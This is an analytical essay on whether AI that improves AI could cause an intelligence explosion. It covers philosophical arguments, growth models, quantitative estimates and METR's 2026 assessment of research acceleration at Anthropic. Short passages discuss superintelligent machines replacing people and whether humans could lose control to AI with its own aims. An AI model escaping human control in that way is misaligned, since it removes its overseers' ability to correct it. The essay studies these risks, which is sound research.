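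One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by putting in far more people and money. Replacing human researchers with AI might help them keep track of what is already known, but the ideas left to discover would still be the harder ones.

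Bottlenecks and physical limits could slow progress as well. If a process has ten equally long parts and nine become instantaneous, the whole is only ten times faster. AI research also needs mines, chip factories and power stations, and it is hard to imagine all of these becoming thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, which limits how much smaller they can get.

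Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, and anyone who relies on this evidence has to explain which of the two better measures intelligence.

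Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more damaging. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by remarking that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human meant that Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about one moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, while the explosion requires the same relationship to hold through a long series of improvements. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer.

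### Which premise decides the matter

Chalmers had already admitted most of this in his 2012 reply. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue, said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the thesis. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the human brain can take in only a limited amount. Good's argument has the same form, so its conclusion can be no more certain than the claim that designing AI differs from teaching in this respect.

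Chalmers thinks it does, but argues that even if AI designs came close to the best possible, the systems could still run faster and in greater numbers. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But the project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone would not have built them. As in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, speed helps most where the work is mostly thought.

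The most substantial answer to Thorstad appeared in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, below Riley Harris's summary of his paper. One commenter cited economic models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Another commenter replied that the paper was about a technological singularity, not the economy. But the same reasoning could apply to research. The number of human researchers grows slowly, because it takes decades to raise and train one. If AI does the research, a better or cheaper system also means more researchers, and their numbers might grow faster than the problems get harder. The chip industry shows that progress can continue for decades while research productivity falls, as long as research effort keeps rising.

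Other commenters thought bottlenecks were less serious than Thorstad does, because researchers can often find a way around them. If data runs short, a company can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. One added that the same reasoning would have led people to predict that no machine could become superhuman at chess. This reply works better for software than for hardware, because chess programs can play millions of games against themselves, while a new chip factory must be built before it can make anything.

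The dispute therefore depends on the third premise, specifically on whether each generation of AI adds research effort faster than the next improvement becomes harder to find. Thorstad's evidence shows that improvements do become harder to find, but it comes from fields in which humans did nearly all the research. His critics have shown that growth can accelerate anyway under certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold. We can't infer from Turing or the drug industry how AI research will go once AI does it, so the best evidence will be measurements of that research.

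AI could transform society even if Thorstad is right about the singularity. He disputes the prediction of growth over many orders of magnitude, but allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten progress "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". A system that was slightly better than a good accountant, and much cheaper, would threaten accountants' jobs even if its intelligence didn't exceed theirs by as much as theirs exceeds a mouse's.

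### From surpassing people to replacing them

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that machines far more intelligent than people will exist. Good did not think this had to end badly. He began his 1965 article by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and in 1962 he had imagined robots that took orders from people and a single great machine under United Nations control. He foresaw unemployment, and thought human scientists might have to "take a back seat". He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

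Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. In his view, such a machine would no more serve people as a tool than people serve rabbits or chimpanzees. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that people would stay in charge, but it doesn't settle what would become of them, since humans have wiped out many species but have not taken over what rabbits do.

The step from superior intelligence to replacement at work assumes that whatever ability grows in the explosion brings the relevant skills with it. Chalmers warns that better programming ability need not bring a better ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace. The argument also leaves out the cost and number of the machines and how control would pass to them. Thorstad points out that showing AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons isn't enough to establish a threat of extinction,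 since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of destroying humanity. If superintelligence arrives slowly, rivals also have longer to compete with any one system.

The case for succession also requires a value judgement. Chalmers thinks that replacing all humans with other systems would plausibly be bad from our own point of view. But he sees a case that it would be good from a neutral one, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Someone who thinks that value depends on something else, such as happiness or love, could accept every step of Good's argument and still see no reason why humans should be replaced.

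## Mathematical models of AI that improves itself

Economists have a standard way of putting the two sides of the dispute over Chalmers's third premise into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is some measure of an AI system's capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time. The constant k is the value of dA/dt when A = 1, and the exponent r determines how much dA/dt changes as A grows. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and if r = 1, it is exponential. If r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a definite date, because doubling A more than doubles dA/dt. Growth with r = 2 is roughly the kind that von Foerster found in world population.

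Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year. Small differences in r then have enormous effects:

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 1.9 | 14 | 30 | 80 |
| r = 1 | 2.0 | 33 | 134 | 1,100 |
| r = 1.2 | 2.1 | 412 | 312 million | infinite since about year 7.1 |

After one year the three curves differ by about 10 percent, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. Anyone who wants to know r in advance must therefore infer it from how research works.

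### Where the exponent comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make only about 1.4 times as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 19 percent each time A doubles. With human researchers alone, progress therefore slows unless their number keeps growing.

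Now let AI do the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

which is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. The number of researchers now rises with A. In the example, each doubling of A still makes ideas harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 19 percent, but it also doubles the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by 41 percent. Together these raise it by about 15 percent, and r is 1.2. Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, so Thorstad could be right that ideas get harder to find and still be wrong that progress must slow down.

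### Estimates of the return on research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β because it corresponds to something they can observe, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. Several papers also call this ratio r, so it is easily confused with Ord's exponent. In the example, the ratio is 1.67 and Ord's exponent is 1.2, but one is above 1 exactly when the other is.

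Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the ratio in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which lies between estimates of eight months for training and just under four months for the cost of running them. Comparing progress in several fields of software with the growth in research effort, they guessed that the ratio was between 1 and 4. All their evidence came from years in which researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments, so they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which only the software improves. This range includes both accelerating progress and progress that fizzles out.

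The inputs are also rough. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a 28 percent yearly gain in efficiency by 7 percent yearly growth in effort, which they inferred from American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of the result, a ratio of 4. They also allowed a factor of up to two for new capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture, but had no direct measurement of this.

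Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned such estimates into probabilities. They imagined AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and held computing power constant. They put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. This figure depends almost entirely on the two ends of the range, because they spread probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. With an upper end of 2, the chance would have been about 43 percent.

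Davidson and Houlden's best-known result is a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year. They assume that half of recent progress came from software, so software alone would have to make more than six years' worth of its usual progress. But they expect software progress to become about eight times as fast as soon as AI that can improve itself arrives (their range is 2 to 32). If the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring eight years of software progress, which is enough. The result therefore depends at least as much on the size of this first jump, which they estimated partly from surveys of AI researchers, as on a feedback loop that keeps speeding up progress. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

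### Can thinking replace experiments?

An AI company could have a million tireless researchers and still lack enough computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how easily a company can make up for a lack of experiments with more thought. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can get by with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding computing power eventually contributes almost nothing.

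In the first case, an explosion occurs when λ is greater than β, the same condition Ord derives. In the second, the growing AI workforce stops helping, so an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if the two are substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing power per researcher. They did, and σ came out at 2.58. But models also grew so much that a full-scale experiment became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of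 near-frontier experiments a company could run, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

So the same data support an explosion or rule it out, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training. A constant error in that fraction would not affect the estimates, but if the fraction changed a lot over time, both could be wrong, and the one based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing in another way.

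Eth and Davidson think AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also make frontier models larger in effect, so the number of frontier-sized experiments does not rise. In the same model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments gives a one-time gain. Only an ability that keeps improving would remove the bottleneck, and nobody knows whether AI would have it.

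### A threshold for acceleration

In July 2026, nine economists tried to state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms that AI companies could measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even with no growth in human labour or computing power. The economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth, as METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the economists, explains in a note on the paper.

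Their condition is a product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They set the first number at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the main research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, so research effort must double for efficiency to double. They set the third at 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make research at least twice as productive, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

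Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9 percent to engineers' productivity. Anthropic's best scores rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The early coding agents had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, but engineers at Anthropic later said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so on these figures the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

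The conclusion depends heavily on the tripling of algorithmic efficiency, which is an estimate for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year when all stages of development are counted. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the recent 9 percent. But if research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. A possible sign of such growth is OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

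The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the earlier ones. METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is most useful for showing which figures would settle the matter. The companies have most of these figures, such as how much they spend on running AI researchers, but haven't published them. Outside researchers have begun to measure some of the others.

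Even if an acceleration begins, it may soon stop. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process, and the others then become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. Some parts are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because many researchers have noticed that agents can contribute on their own but take only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", which would look like an explosion while it lasted.

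A wider loop could keep AI improving. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI still more capable. Models that hold computing power constant leave this loop out, so they may underestimate growth over several years. The wider loop is slower than the software loop because chips and power stations take time to build.

### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became a slightly better researcher at every instant. In reality, it has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that whether a mathematical singularity is possible depends on it.

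If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1 and with time in years, it goes to infinity after exactly one year. If instead each generation takes a year and adds A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is never infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whatever rule sets the size of the improvements, as long as the generation time has a minimum.

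A can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many generations fit before it. Ord's theorem gives two conditions for this. The generation times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and A must grow without limit from one generation to the next. The second condition is weak, since A could rise by just 1 in each generation and there would still be a singularity if the generations shortened fast enough.

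The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double each time. If the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the nth n² times, the generation times still add up to a finite total, about 3.3 years if the first takes two. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, there is no singularity, because the total grows without limit, though slowly. The first hundred generations take about ten years and the first thousand about fifteen.

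A minimum generation time removes the singularity from Solomonoff's series. The table gives the speed of the computers, as a multiple of their speed at the start, if no doubling can take less than a certain time:

| Shortest possible doubling | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 | infinite | – |
| One month | 4 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Six months | 4 | 16 | 64 |

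Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum length for the loop in which AI improves itself. Once the loop reaches that minimum, growth becomes an ordinary exponential, doubling every month or every six months. Some loops are very short, since an AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes it a good researcher. A better training method takes months to improve the AI, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

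Eth and Davidson are more hopeful that the loop can keep getting shorter. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of 3 to shorten a two-month training run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Training time would approach zero only if the company could keep finding such improvements indefinitely, and training is only one part of the loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take increasing resources.

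If Ord is right, a strong feedback loop will by default produce growth that is faster than exponential for a while but has no singularity. He expects progress to follow the exponential trend set by human researchers at first, then accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls. When the generation time can fall no further, he expects growth to settle into a much steeper exponential and finally level off as capability nears some ceiling. Rising growth rates therefore don't show that a singularity is approaching. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would be about 300 times as high after a year, but it would never become infinite.

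This correction to the mathematics offers little reassurance, because a 262,144-fold increase in five years would overwhelm most institutions about as thoroughly as an infinite one. Ord points out that even if AI research became ten times faster and then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which show how close each company is to the minimum. The generation time is also easier to observe than r. Even a precise value of r for the past few years could not confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

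### What the equations leave out

In most of these models, A is efficiency. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers, but the copies need not be more intelligent. Ord therefore says the models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, which nobody has yet modelled properly.

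One measure can also become infinite while another stays finite. Suppose A is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, A becomes infinite, but its accuracy only rises to 100 percent. Ord applies the same point to the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea.

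Even a real explosion might be confined to a few fields. AI research needs skills such as programming, whose results a computer can check quickly and easily. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. AI could then make great discoveries in mathematics while improving only slowly at running a hospital ward.

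None of the equations models people being replaced. Whitfill and Wu write the total amount of research labour as L = H + AK/c, where H is the number of human researchers, K is the computing power for running AI researchers, and c is the amount that each basic copy needs. As A grows, the second term becomes far larger than H, but H stays the same, so the human researchers keep their jobs and still contribute a little. The equation doesn't cover the wages and management decisions that would determine whether a company went on paying them. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction. They define research as automatable once AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, but add that companies might still employ people because new methods spread slowly or because the law requires it.

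The models don't include governments, voters or an AI with aims of its own, so they can't show whether people would lose control. They include people's decisions only as assumptions. For example, Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to understand what its AI has discovered, to make sure the next system is safe, or to assess the legal risks. Each pause would lengthen the generation time.

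## An outside measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research

The feedback loop in those equations runs inside a handful of companies, which publish little about it. In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders from METR examine the loop at Anthropic. The METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

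METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the conclusion was the judgement of most of the staff involved.

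### How firm is the factor of two?

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newer trend is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies that the older one was about 15.

The interval allows for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other ways, the result ranged from 1.1, hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, in which case some of its acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

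The result also depends on internal models that the public has never used. From the released models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. But dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. If so, progress is still accelerating, but part of the year's gain came from a jump that may not be repeated.

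### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that figure to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. At the low end of METR's range, the same share would mean AI had raised the pace to only about 1.24 times the old one.

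METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. One critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that one factor may be the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI began to train such models in 2024 using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Its scores on the public index then began to rise about twice as fast, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same improvement arriving later at a second company. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because they weren't yet good enough, and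 neither company has sped up twice.

This alternative is serious, and it would also help explain why the figure for all developers is lower, since much of the industry's acceleration would fall in the earlier period. It can also be tested. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, and OpenAI, whose researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, should accelerate a second time. If the cause was a new training method, both companies should continue at roughly their present pace.

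METR may already have evidence that answers the objection, but readers can't see it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the dispute.

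The public therefore has to judge METR as well as its evidence. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

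### A threshold at two

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when automation is a plausible reason for the speedup.

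In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public statement was defensible but misleadingly suggested that the speedup was well below the threshold of 2.

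In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had acknowledged in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks METR's figures show that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

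METR had found larger faults in an earlier risk report, from February. That report relied partly on a small survey of staff, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, but mainly because of evidence that appeared later.

### What the companies report

The companies' own figures show how quickly their researchers have come to depend on AI. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported that the 10 percent of its researchers who used AI most each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August.

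Claude can lead research without fully automating it. Anthropic grades its research tasks by level of automation, and when Todd extended the trend, he put about half a year between those two stages. The share is also calculated as if the work came in comparable units, so Claude could lead a quarter of it while people still did most of what was hardest or most important. METR's findings suggest something like this, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. However, researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

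Spending on agents measures how much people use AI, but is a poor measure of what they gain from it. Counts of code have a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His conclusion holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. An internal Anthropic test measures AI's contribution more directly by having each new model make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made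 the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

A model that makes one piece of code 52 times as fast does not make the whole company 52 times as fast. Cotra calculates how much faster software must improve to double the overall rate of AI progress. Models improve through greater training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires three times as much growth from software (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software normally supplies two thirds, it needs to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

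Software progress needs experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she estimates that the acceleration would require about ten times as much labour today, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside.

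Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about twelvefold. This is weak confirmation, because METR's own research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's assumption about experiments lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If experiments were as irreplaceable as in their pessimistic case, no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace without far more computing power for experiments. So if METR is right about what caused the acceleration, that case is probably too pessimistic.

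### Mathematics as a preview

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, cites METR's finding but was more impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. That autumn, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

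Patel expects AI research to go the same way. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Ord had cautioned that AI was starting to automate proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and he thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept may be worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can use one that works before anyone understands why.

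His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already noticed the value of attention, a way for a model to connect distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and Patel thinks AI is good at this sort of persistent search for combinations of known ideas. But hindsight makes the search look easier than it was, because a researcher in 2015 would have had to test many promising combinations. Software can check a formal proof without training a new model, but testing a training method requires experiments, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that AI can have the ideas, but weaker evidence about how fast a company can find out which ones work.

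Two weeks later, Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One critic, who uses AI at work every day, had written that he was not seeing anything like this. Patel largely accepts the observation. He says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor. But he claims that models that are narrowly good at AI research will produce successors that are good at much else, just as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything.

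Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define a metric the model can't game before the model can improve on it, and that this is most of the work. Patel's best answer is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A computer can calculate this loss, and lower loss has gone along with broader ability. He also suggests measuring how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or testing whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

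The video game is a bad example for his case. Astra already masters the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person, yet Patel says GPT-6 still can't edit his videos. Programming has a similar gap between passing a test and doing the job. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' solutions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

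Wu also thought Patel had overlooked the difficulty of producing good training data. Patel replied by citing a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from new ways to filter text or generate it artificially. People who know only machine learning can do that work, so AI that is good at machine learning might be able to do it too. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it leaves open where a model would get the data to learn a job whose results are slow to appear or hard to score. Patel and his first critic agree that AI is still poor at those jobs.

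### Whether the loop will strengthen

METR has roughly estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. At Anthropic, AI probably helps people produce better AI considerably faster than they could without it, at least on well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between its index and broader real-world ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that the best models solve so much of them that further gains are hard to see.

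An intelligence explosion needs more than a feedback loop of this size, because the pace of progress has to keep rising. METR's headline figure comes from comparing the trend before October 2025 with a steeper one after it, and a company that doubled its speed once and then held it would produce the same result. The human workforce and computing power were also growing throughout, whereas Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by asking whether progress would speed up without growth in either.

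Cotra thinks the reasonable default is that better models will speed up researchers more and more, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but Anthropic's redactions include the details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

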